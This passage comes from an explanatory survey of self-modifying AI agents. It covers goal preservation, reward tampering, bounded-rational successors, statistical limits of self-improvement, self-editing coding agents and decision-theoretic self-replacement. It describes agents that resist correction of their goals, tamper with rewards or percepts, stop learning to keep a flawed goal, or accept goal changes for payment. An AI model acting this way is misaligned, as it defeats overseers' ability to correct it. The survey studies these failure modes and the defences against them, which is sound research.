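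The paper's appendix suggests a simpler way to see why self-modification brings no benefit here. If an agent rewrites itself repeatedly, the world actions that it and its successors would perform after every possible sequence of percepts together form an ordinary policy that never rewrites anything. Under modification-independence, this policy has the same value. The agent therefore cannot achieve more by choosing successors one at a time than by choosing one good policy at the start.

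Hibbard (2012) had already proved a version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Proposition 4). Hibbard's agent also chooses its next policy together with an action, and the environment can neither read nor alter its program. A strictly better policy would have to do better after some percept. This is impossible because the agent's current policy already picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every percept, so the agent never modifies itself.

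Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, reasoning that it otherwise has no reason to make the effort. Theorem 16 does not need this assumption. All of a realistic agent's modifications are harmless even if it breaks ties at random. This matters because, as Everitt, Filan and their co-authors point out, Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents. In the chess example, an ignorant agent that stays the same whenever two options are tied would never submit the command, but a different tie-breaking rule could lead it to destroy its ability to play.

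Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its predictions under Proposition 4. It does so by learning from its history, which the framework already includes, since it cannot judge a new way of predicting by looking ahead with the old one.

### Must an agent judge by its present goals?

The theorems leave open whether rationality requires an agent to judge the future by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating *means-rationality*, the requirement to take suitable means to one's goals. By the time the agent fails to achieve the old goal, it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects a goal while holding it.

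A critic in a forum discussion of the paper tests this with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. If she doesn't press it, she no longer wants a blue wall on the second day, so leaving it unpainted is not irrational. But when she decides not to press the button, she still has the goal and knows she must keep it to achieve it. The critic concludes that she is irrational at that moment. The paper's reply is that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, as long as it will no longer have the goal when it fails.

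Another participant suggests that the paper simply describes the hedonistic agents of Theorem 14. One of its authors disagrees, saying that a hedonistic agent changes its goals because the new ones are easier to satisfy, whereas the paper claims only that an agent would not be making a mistake if it gave up its goal. The author also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

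The critic's argument seems decisive for a realistic agent. The agent's present utility function ranks whole futures, including those in which its goals have changed, so it already ranks a future with an unpainted wall lower. The timing argument is stronger against the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals, because that claim assumes that having a goal means ranking whole futures. The theorems support a narrower version of Omohundro's argument, in which goal preservation follows from how an agent evaluates its options, not from intelligence alone.

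### Limits of the guarantee

Theorem 16 covers every sequence of percepts, but only the actions that the agent chooses. Suppose the chess agent replaces itself with a program that resigns whenever it has lost its queen on the second move. If neither program would ever lose its queen that early, this flaw has no effect and the theorem allows it. But if a hardware fault made the agent play a move it had not chosen, the flaw could make it lose the game. The theorem also doesn't apply when the environment can rewrite the agent, as it can in Ring and Orseau's model of agents that falsify their percepts.

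The guarantee also requires the agent to know how each action would change it. A realistic agent that didn't know what the chess interface's hidden command did could submit it. The model assumes perfect optimization too, so the guarantee may fail for an agent that can only estimate the effects of a change.

A realistic agent protects a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. If its designers made a mistake in u₁ and tried to correct it, the agent would resist, because the correction makes the future worse according to u₁. Some methods of teaching an agent its goals start with a rough utility function and improve it as the agent learns. A realistic agent would want to modify itself to stop learning, so that it kept its initial rough utility function.

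The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring. Suppose the chess agent makes a random move on one step in ten, in case its beliefs about the game are wrong. If a random move earns 0.1 and its usual move earns 0.6, the agent averages 0.55 a step. By its own estimates, removing the random moves from the next step on would be worth 0.9 × (0.05 × 10) = 0.45. But if its beliefs are wrong, this change might remove its only way of finding out.

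Another gap is that an agent can preserve its utility function and still falsify its percepts, as with the delusion box described earlier. Hibbard addresses this by defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead of its percepts.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a yes-or-no variable in its environment. It scores 1 for each correct prediction of the variable's next value and 0 otherwise. The variable keeps its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. An agent that observes the variable is always right on the three steps and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it fed itself false observations, it could only guess and would average 0.5, so it keeps observing the variable. This solution requires the designer to describe the variable well enough for the agent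 to identify it in a model that it has not yet learned. Hibbard also notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent would have no reason to keep observing once it had an accurate model.

### Following the causal paths

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) returns to these agents using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams show the agent's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world, with arrows for causal influence. The agent can have a motive to change something as a means to more reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions through that thing to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out such a motive but cannot prove that the agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may depend on another.

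The running example is an agent on a grid that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number itself by stepping on a particular square.

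A standard reinforcement-learning agent seeks the rewards it will actually receive, which depend directly on what the reward function becomes. Its best policy is to set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collect both. Like the hedonistic agent, it judges the future by the goals it will have then.

One remedy is to make the agent evaluate possible futures with its present reward function. This removes the direct path from the later reward function to the reward, but an indirect path remains, because the later reward function affects the agent's later actions, which affect how many rocks end up in the goal area. The paper calls an agent that takes this path into account *TI-considering* (for "time-inconsistency"). This agent corresponds to the realistic agent. It collects rocks and avoids both the user and the special squares.

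A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its future actions, much like the ignorant agent. In its planning diagram, no path leads from the later reward function to the reward. The agent neither avoids the user nor changes the numbers itself, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds as intended.

Indifference to self-modification, a danger in Theorem 15, is useful here because it lets the user correct the agent. But a TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether protection from accidents or the user's ability to make changes is more important.

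The learning algorithm may affect which kind of agent results. Some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of an action from what the learner actually does next, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning assumes that the learner will take the best action next, and may naturally be TI-ignoring.

### When changing goals pays

The diagrams also break modification-independence into three assumptions. The reward function must be *private* (it affects the world only through the agent's actions), *uninformative* (it gives the agent no evidence about what will happen next), and *state-based* (rewards depend on the state of the world, not on what the reward function is at the time). If all three hold, the only motive a TI-considering agent can have regarding its later reward function is to preserve it. If just the first and third hold, a TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence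 that function.

The exceptions Omohundro mentions can be understood as failures of these assumptions. Privacy fails when others can inspect the agent's goals. An agent might then add a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and let potential attackers see this desire. If the threat deters them, the agent may never have to carry it out. Similarly, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) suggests that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. Privacy also fails if the utility function takes up a lot of storage, in which case the agent might delete parts it never expects to use.

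Threats and payments can also lead an agent to accept a change to its goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose owner wants it to value checkers as well. Suppose the robot now earns 0.6 a step from chess, but would earn only 0.3 from the next step on if it had to divide its time. The discount factor is again 0.9. By the robot's present goals, accepting the change is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 10) = 3.3, and staying as it is is worth 6, so it would give up as much as 2.7 to prevent the change. But if the owner would otherwise switch it off before the next step, refusing is worth only 0.6, and the robot accepts. Omohundro suggests that a poor system might also adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products in return for money.

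The robot uses its present goals to evaluate both decisions. A realistic agent can therefore choose to change its goals if the change itself brings a reward. Theorem 16 excludes these cases by assuming that such a change never brings a reward in itself.

The second assumption fails if the user's reaction to a changed reward function would tell the agent something useful. The agent might then change the function just to see the reaction. The third fails if the goal refers to itself. Omohundro's example is an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function equals zero. It maximizes that utility by overwriting the function with zero.

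### Learning a goal without defending the old one

A designer may want an agent that plans for corrections without resisting them. One way is to have the agent treat the user's intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. A correction then changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal.

For example, suppose that delivering the right kind of object earns 1 at every step and the wrong kind −1, that the discount factor is 0.9, and that consulting the user takes one step, which earns nothing. An agent that thinks rocks and diamonds are equally likely to be right expects 0 if it starts work immediately and 0.9 × 10 = 9 if it consults the user first, so it goes to the user. A realistic agent with a fixed goal of collecting rocks would instead value starting work at 10 and visiting a user who will make it collect diamonds at −9.

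This method requires the designer to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so cannot learn the relationship. Feedback that the agent has tampered with is especially hard to interpret, since it may no longer reflect a sensible user's choices.

Another method avoids this difficulty by having the agent maximize the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent gains nothing by manipulating the real reward function, because that would not change the hypothetical one. To work out the hypothetical function, the agent must learn how the user makes corrections, and the user must make them in the same way in the real and hypothetical situations.

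Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with a motive to seek information. That is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about what they want. An agent that treats feedback as evidence can also ignore a correction it considers uninformative. This helps if the user has made a mistake, but if the agent has misjudged the correction, it will keep pursuing the wrong goal.

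## Self-modification by agents with limited computation or data

The guarantee that a realistic agent never chooses a worse successor holds only if the agent always finds the best action. Real agents have limited computing time and data, so their choices are nearly optimal at best. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that even a nearly optimal agent can eventually lose everything by rewriting itself.

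### How a small error grows

They use the model from the previous section, in which an agent with discount factor γ can earn at most 1/(1 − γ) from any step onward. An *ε-optimizer* is an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice.

The value of a choice includes what the agent's successors will do, but later steps count for less. Suppose that the agent's successors will lose an amount δ, counted from step t on. At step 1 the agent values that loss at only γ^(t−1) × δ. If its total error at step 1 is at most ε, then γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, so

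δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), when there is nothing more to lose.

Tětek and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss comes close to the limit. Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1. The agent has a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth 0, so it can earn at most 10. Each program names a new program as its successor. The first 44 programs take the good action, and all the later ones take the bad action. For the first program, the cost of those bad actions is

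0.9^44 × 10 ≈ 0.097

which is within the permitted error of 0.1. But the cost looks larger from later steps.

| Step | Loss from that step on | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 23 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 38 | 4.78 | 4.93 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

Better optimization helps little. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 delays the earliest possible bad action from step 45 to step 67, and each further tenfold reduction adds only about 22 steps. The discount factor matters more. With ε at 0.1, the agent can start acting badly after 5 steps if γ is 0.5, and after 688 steps if γ is 0.99.

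A policy that never rewrites itself could also take the good action 44 times and the bad one ever after, and at step 1 it would be just as close to optimal. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves therefore depends on assuming that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step. This is plausible for a program that plans afresh each time with the same skill. After self-modification, a different program makes the later choices, so this reason no longer applies. In the example, ε is 0.1, and the second program already exceeds it slightly, with a loss of 0.108. To keep the loss within ε at every step, a designer needs a guarantee that covers each successor's choices as well as the first program's.

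The limit also applies only on average. In an example adapted from the paper, the agent's first percept has a 0.01 probability of being unusual. The agent names a successor that will act badly forever after the unusual percept and well otherwise, which a perfect optimizer would never do. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09, which is again within the permitted error, but one such agent in a hundred gets nothing from the second step on.

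This decline matters if the designer cares about step 45 as much as step 1 and used discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. It doesn't matter to a designer who does care less about later steps, since the total loss is then only ε. Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and don't claim that a typical agent would decline this way. They also assume that nobody can correct the agent. They doubt that telling the agent how large its errors are would help, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

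### Errors that do not grow

The paper's other three kinds of agent optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. The last column of this table gives examples with γ = 0.9.

| Agent | What is wrong | Most it can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-misaligned | Its utility for each step is off by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10 if ε is 0.01 |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities for the next percept are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 out of 10 if ε is 0.01 |
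| ε-impatient | Its discount factor γ is below the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γ^k = 1/2 | 87 out of 100 if γ* is 0.99 |

The first formula contains a factor of 2 because the agent may both overrate the policy it chooses by ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best policy by the same amount.

These losses are no larger at step 1,000 than at step 1, and they are the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. Because the agent optimizes perfectly by its own beliefs and goals, it never chooses a successor that is worse by those standards, so its successors inherit its mistakes but don't add to them.

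Such errors can still be serious. Suppose the impatient agent in the table can choose either a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, or nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. It values the first option at 5.2 and the second at 4.8, so it takes the first. With the correct discount factor, the values are 6.8 and 93.2.

Wrong beliefs can also do great harm if the agent is patient. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent gets a reward of 1 at each step until something goes wrong, and nothing after that. A safe action never goes wrong and a risky one goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, but the agent believes that both go wrong 1 per cent of the time. It therefore has no reason to avoid the risky action. If it always takes that action, its expected total discounted reward is about 33 instead of 100.

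An agent may have all four faults at once. The paper proves that its loss is then at most the sum of the limits for the individual faults, so any error in optimization, however small, allows the total loss to grow.

### When an agent can still learn

An agent with limited data may rewrite itself into something that can no longer learn reliably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study an agent that learns from examples to predict labels, such as whether an email is spam. They divide what it can change into five "axes": its learning algorithm, the family of predictors it can represent, its architecture (how its parts are connected), the machine it runs on, and the rule it uses to choose and approve changes.

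Their main result concerns the capacity of the predictors the agent can reach, measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each predictor in a family labels every number above some threshold "yes" and the rest "no". The family can give a single number either label, but it can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no", so its VC dimension is 1. Families that can fit more complicated patterns have higher capacity.

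A family of predictors is *distribution-free learnable* if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to get that close to the lowest error any predictor in the family achieves, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this property if and only if the set of all predictors it can reach has finite capacity.

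Suppose first that the capacity is at most K. With m examples and probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's error on the examples is within

c × √((K + log(1/δ))/m)

of its true error, where c is a constant. The predictor that does best on the examples is then at most twice this distance from the best in its family. The bound covers every predictor the agent could reach, so it holds however many times the agent rewrites itself.

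If there is no limit on capacity, the agent can reach a family of predictors that can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way. If the inputs are equally likely and a coin flip fixes each label, a learner that sees 500 examples must guess the labels of at least 500 unseen inputs. Its expected error is therefore at least 25 per cent, although some predictor in the family makes no errors. More examples would help with this family, but the agent can also reach larger ones, so no fixed number of examples is always enough.

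The words "taken together" correct an earlier version of the paper, which limited the capacity of each family separately. That limit is too weak. For example, an agent could rewrite itself as a fixed table of answers to the examples it has seen. Each table is a family with one predictor and has capacity 0, but together the tables can label any set of inputs in any way.

Changes to the architecture matter because they change which predictors are available, so the same condition applies. A better learning algorithm cannot make up for unlimited capacity. Moving to another general-purpose computer does not change how many examples the agent needs. A machine with a fixed number of memory states, however, can make even the threshold predictors unlearnable, because it cannot store enough different thresholds.

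Wang and colleagues also show that an agent may give up learnability by choice. Their agent makes a change when it can prove that its utility will rise immediately, without considering the effect on later learning. If its utility rewards fit to the data plus a bonus for capacity, and the agent can always find a change that increases capacity without worsening the fit, it will keep making such changes. The proof depends on the bonus, because an agent rewarded only for fit would gain nothing from further growth once it fitted its data perfectly.

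### The Two-Gate rule

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it passes two tests. The new predictor must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with capacity at most K. It must also reduce the error on a separate set of validation examples by at least 2s + τ, where s is the most by which validation error is likely to differ from true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is a chosen margin. When no predictor differs by more than s,

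new true error ≤ new validation error + s ≤ old validation error − s − τ ≤ old true error − τ

Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.40, cannot fall below 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most 15 changes. It can reuse the same validation examples for every change, because s covers the whole family at once. The final predictor will be close to the best in the agent's final family, but that family may not be the best one the cap allows.

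The rule works only if the agent cannot weaken it, so the designer must either make it unchangeable or require that any change to it preserve the cap. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related scheme in which each change needs statistical evidence of improvement and a single limit applies to the total risk from all changes.

An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper reports two small experiments. In the first, which had five runs, agents with 150 training examples and 60 validation examples could use polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. One agent accepted any increase in capacity that did not raise its training error, and its error on 1,000 test examples reached 0.409. The other followed the Two-Gate rule, and its test error reached 0.350. The second experiment, with 500 training examples and 20 runs, kept the predictors the same and varied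 only the amount of training. One agent stopped once its update steps added up to a preset total, while the other continued for 50,000 iterations and ended with a larger gap between test and training error.

The first experiment only weakly supports the rule as stated. The cap was 31, and a degree-30 polynomial in one variable has 31 coefficients. If the experiment counted capacity this way, the cap excluded nothing, and only the validation test limited which predictors were accepted. That test was also much looser than the theory requires. With K at 31, 60 validation examples and δ at 0.05, the square root in the formula is about 0.75. If c were 1, a new predictor would have to reduce the error by more than 1.5 to be accepted, which is impossible for an error rate. The experiment used c = 0.10, which is too low to guarantee improvement for every possible source of data. Keeping c at 1 and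 lowering the required reduction, 2s, to 0.1 would take about 13,600 validation examples.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Large neural networks often predict well even though their capacity is far too high for these bounds to be useful. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single model but argue that the risk accumulates over hundreds of changes, a claim their experiments did not test. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), the same researchers warn that an agent could keep performing well while its changes make it less responsive to later correction.

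### Coding agents that edit themselves

Some recent coding agents rewrite themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents one that edits its own source code. It cannot change the language model it runs on, or the procedure that keeps an archive of versions and uses scores on a set of programming tasks to pick which to modify next. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELITE, which also edits only the code around a fixed language model. ELITE tries out seven modifications separately, combines those that seem compatible, and accepts the result if it passes automatic checks, such as whether the code compiles and its main functions run.

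Neither system shows that a change is best for its long-run goals, so the theorem about perfect optimizers does not apply. In one ELITE run, five accepted changes together raised the success rate from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent, although two of them lowered it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, is a little closer to the sequential models because it evaluates a version by how well its descendants perform.

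These systems also lack the Two-Gate rule's cap and margin. Limiting the length of the code would cap capacity, since labelling k inputs in every possible way takes 2^k different programs. But a limit of 100 kilobytes would allow a capacity of up to 800,000, far too much for the 60 tasks that Ren and colleagues used. In their comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its success rate on those tasks from 60.0 to 86.7 per cent. On a second benchmark, which it had not used for selection, its rate fell from 64.0 to 63.3 per cent. ELITE, which used no task results to choose its changes, reached 85.6 per cent on the first benchmark and 73.3 per cent on the second.

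Both systems do keep part of the acceptance procedure out of the agent's control, as the Two-Gate rule requires. ELITE's checks test only whether the program works, not how well it solves tasks. But when Ren and colleagues removed them, the success rate on the 60 tasks ended at 59.4 per cent, slightly below where it started.

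## Decision theories that recommend their own replacement

An agent with unlimited computing power and a goal it wants to keep may still have a reason to rewrite itself, because its decision theory may recommend switching to a different theory. A decision theory is *self-recommending* if an agent using it to choose a decision theory would choose the same one. CDT and EDT both fail this test in some situations, and researchers disagree about whether this shows that the theories are wrong.

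### The successor a causal agent would choose

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a four-stage example in which a CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies the agent at time 2, each of the two agents can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play a prisoner's dilemma at time 4. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

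At time 1, a rewrite also changes the copy that someone will make later. Becoming a cooperator is therefore worth 2 and staying the same is worth 1, so the agent rewrites itself. If it misses this chance, it will not rewrite itself at time 3, even though its goal and the game are the same, because a rewrite then no longer affects the copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1.

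The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its program at 7 o'clock. If a reliable predictor will read the program after 7, installing a one-boxing program will almost certainly cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. If the predictor read the old program at 6, the rewrite cannot affect what is in the box, so a two-boxing program is worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore installs a program that takes one box if the predictor read the new program and both boxes if the predictor read the old one.

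Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this successor. The cut-off depends on where the predictor got its information, not on when it filled the box. If the predictor studied the original agent at 6, worked out what that agent would become, and filled the box at 8, the successor still takes both boxes. Any agents the successor creates keep the same cut-off.

This successor follows neither CDT nor EDT.

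| Problem | CDT | CDT's successor | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, predictor read the new program | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb, predictor read the old program | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Both boxes transparent and full, predictor read the new program | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Pet | Pet | Don't pet |

In the third problem, an EDT agent takes both boxes because it can already see the million. The CDT agent, choosing a program in advance, wants one that leaves the $1,000 behind, because the predictor provides the million only for such a program. In the last problem, rewriting the program has no effect on the parasite, so the CDT agent has no reason to change how it treats kittens.

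An EDT agent would also replace its theory in some cases. In the *evidential blackmail* problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. After getting the message, an EDT agent pays, since paying is evidence that there is no scandal. But an agent that pays gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so it loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. An EDT agent would therefore rewrite itself to refuse before any message arrives.

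The cut-off in the CDT agent's successor lets anyone who has the original program exploit it. In *retro blackmail*, a researcher with a copy of that program can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will do so only if confident of being paid. Before the researcher decides, the agent can install a patch that makes it refuse to pay.

An agent that reasons causally concludes that the patch cannot help. The researcher predicts the agent's behavior by running its old program, and the agent's choice now does not affect that run. If the simulated agent installs the patch, the researcher will not release the virus, whatever the real agent does. If the simulated agent declines, the virus will come anyway, and refusing to pay will cost $50 million more than paying. So the agent declines the patch, the simulated agent does the same, and the researcher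 releases the virus. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calculates that the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, which the forum writer Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, CDT and EDT agents both regret in advance what they will later do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

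Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to paying if they could. But once the coin has landed heads, both refuse. Paying now causes only a loss, and it cannot be evidence of a prize because the agent already knows that the coin did not land tails. A UDT agent pays, because it evaluates its response using its beliefs from before the toss.

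A UDT agent can still use evidence. Demski and colleagues also consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and let the agent watch some practice flips before the real one. The right action then depends on how Omega decides whether to give the agent the prize.

In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice flips it actually saw. If those flips make the probability of heads q, a policy of paying is worth

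(1 − q) × 100 − q × 10 = 100 − 110q

so the agent should pay if q is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. Since every bias was equally likely at first, q equals the number of heads plus 1, divided by the number of flips plus 2. Nine heads in nine flips make it exactly 10/11. The agent therefore pays after eight heads in a row but refuses after ten.

In Version B, Omega gives the prize with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the series of practice flips it might have seen. Suppose a particular series has probability w. Deciding to pay after that series raises the chance of the prize by w if the real flip lands tails, which is worth 0.5 × w × 100 = 50w in advance, and costs at most 10w. The agent should therefore pay no matter which flips it sees, even a hundred heads in a row.

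Demski and colleagues conclude that a UDT agent takes account of the practice flips exactly when Omega does. More generally, it can respond to an observation in the ordinary way if its response barely affects what would happen after other observations or how likely each observation is.

### One response or a whole policy

The computer engineer Wei Dai first set out UDT in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm that has its own source code and a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and must choose an output. Dai's original version, now called UDT 1.0, differs from EDT in leaving out the observation, as the LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses all the responses together. If o is what the agent observes and u is its utility, the rules are:

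- EDT: choose the action a with the highest expected u, given that "I have observed o and I do a"
- UDT 1.0: choose the action a with the highest expected u, given that "my response to o is a"
- UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest expected u, given that "my policy is π", then do what π says for o

Both versions of UDT calculate these expectations from the agent's prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that an agent following UDT 1.1 needs to calculate them only once, as long as it remembers the policy it chose.

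An example from Demski and colleagues shows how the two versions differ. Someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Under UDT 1.1 the agent compares four policies. Pressing green twice is worth $10, red twice $5 and the two mixed policies nothing, so it presses green both times. Under UDT 1.0 it chooses each press separately. Suppose its prior gives a probability g that the other press is green, whatever it does on this one. Pressing green then has an expected value of 10g dollars and pressing red 5(1 − g), so it presses red if g is below one third. For example, if g is 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4. The agent can therefore press red both times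 and get $5 instead of $10, although each choice looks right by itself.

The trap arises only if the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, the agent would have only one response to choose, and UDT 1.0 would recommend green. It would also recommend green if the agent's prior assigned probability 1 to the two presses matching.

UDT 1.1 avoids this problem but requires far more computation, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to choose every response in a single calculation, because real agents have to do new thinking in new situations.

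Choosing whole policies is also not enough to escape retro blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that a version of CDT that compared policies would still pay, because it would treat the researcher's simulation as causally separate from the agent. UDT adds the idea that every run of the same algorithm gives the same output, including a run that finished before the agent chose. A UDT agent would therefore install the patch. But the paper gives no fully satisfactory way to define what would happen if an algorithm gave an output that it does not give.

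### Rational acts and useful dispositions

Demski and colleagues argue that a theory which recommends switching to another theory is "in some sense inconsistent", citing CDT in Newcomb's problem as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT, arose from the same concern, and Dai developed UDT in response to it. On this view, if an agent can see by its own standards that another decision theory would serve it better, its designer should have used that theory from the start.

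Causal decision theorists reply that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the acts it leads to are irrational. Derek Parfit gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

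In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz applies this kind of distinction to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. On this view, taking both boxes is rational even though almost everyone who takes one box ends up much richer. An agent that foresees this has good reason to make itself a one-boxer, but one-boxing is still irrational. In a separate discussion, Schwarz accepts that an attractive form of CDT violates the principle that anyone who can rationally choose a plan can also rationally carry it out.

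David Gauthier rejected the separation, arguing in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that if a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational, so are the choices that follow from it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes his later work as a forerunner of UDT's method of choosing whole policies. Parfit's example seems to count against Gauthier, since few people would call the drugged man's behaviour rational. But the drug works by disrupting the man's reasoning, whereas a one-boxing program can reason well and follow a different rule.

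Recommending its own replacement does not by itself show that a theory is defective, because any theory would do so in some environment. If a billionaire paid a million dollars to every agent that deleted UDT from its code, a UDT agent would delete it. Demski and colleagues therefore need a fairness assumption to prove that UDT agents have no wish to rewrite themselves. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses a similar condition. It proves that a policy-based theory called PDT yields the highest expected utility of any decision theory if the agents' models are correct and the theory they follow affects their utility only through the act it recommends.

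Newcomb's predictor is fair in the sense that it rewards any agent that takes one box, whatever theory the agent follows. Counterfactual mugging is less clearly fair, because after tails the agent's reward depends on what it would have done after heads. The problem is fair only if "what an agent does" includes its responses in situations that do not arise, and a causal theorist can reject that definition. Much of the argument therefore depends on which fairness assumption is chosen.

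Passing the test is also weak evidence in a theory's favour. An agent whose rule was "never change this rule, and otherwise take the first option on the list" would keep that rule forever. The absent-minded driver described earlier had only one stable program, and it was worse than a program he would have wanted to replace.

The distinction between acts and dispositions answers the charge of inconsistency, because the best theory of what to do now need not be the best theory to have. It also makes the dispute less important to a designer, since both sides would install a program that one-boxes when the predictor will read that program. They still disagree about which program to install when the prediction relies on information from before the installation. In retro blackmail, for example, agents that accept the patch avoid the virus, while causal agents lose $100 million. A causal theorist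 can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the researcher treats agents that accept the patch better.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise that keeps the recommendations of UDT and similar theories but explains them as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as separate from decision theory. This resembles resolute choice and raises the same question of why the present self should honour a plan that no longer benefits it.

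Another option is to keep CDT and change the agent's beliefs about where it is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers an agent that thinks it may be a simulation inside the predictor's mind. If it is, its choice causes the real box to be full or empty. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being a simulation and cares about the money the real agent gets. One-boxing then gains s × $1,000,000 and loses (1 − s) × $1,000 in expectation, so a CDT agent takes one box if s is above 1/1,001. Such an agent has no need to replace CDT in this problem. The belief is hard to justify when the predictor doesn't run a simulation, but the paper suggests that perhaps the agent should identify with the prediction anyway.

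### Learning before committing

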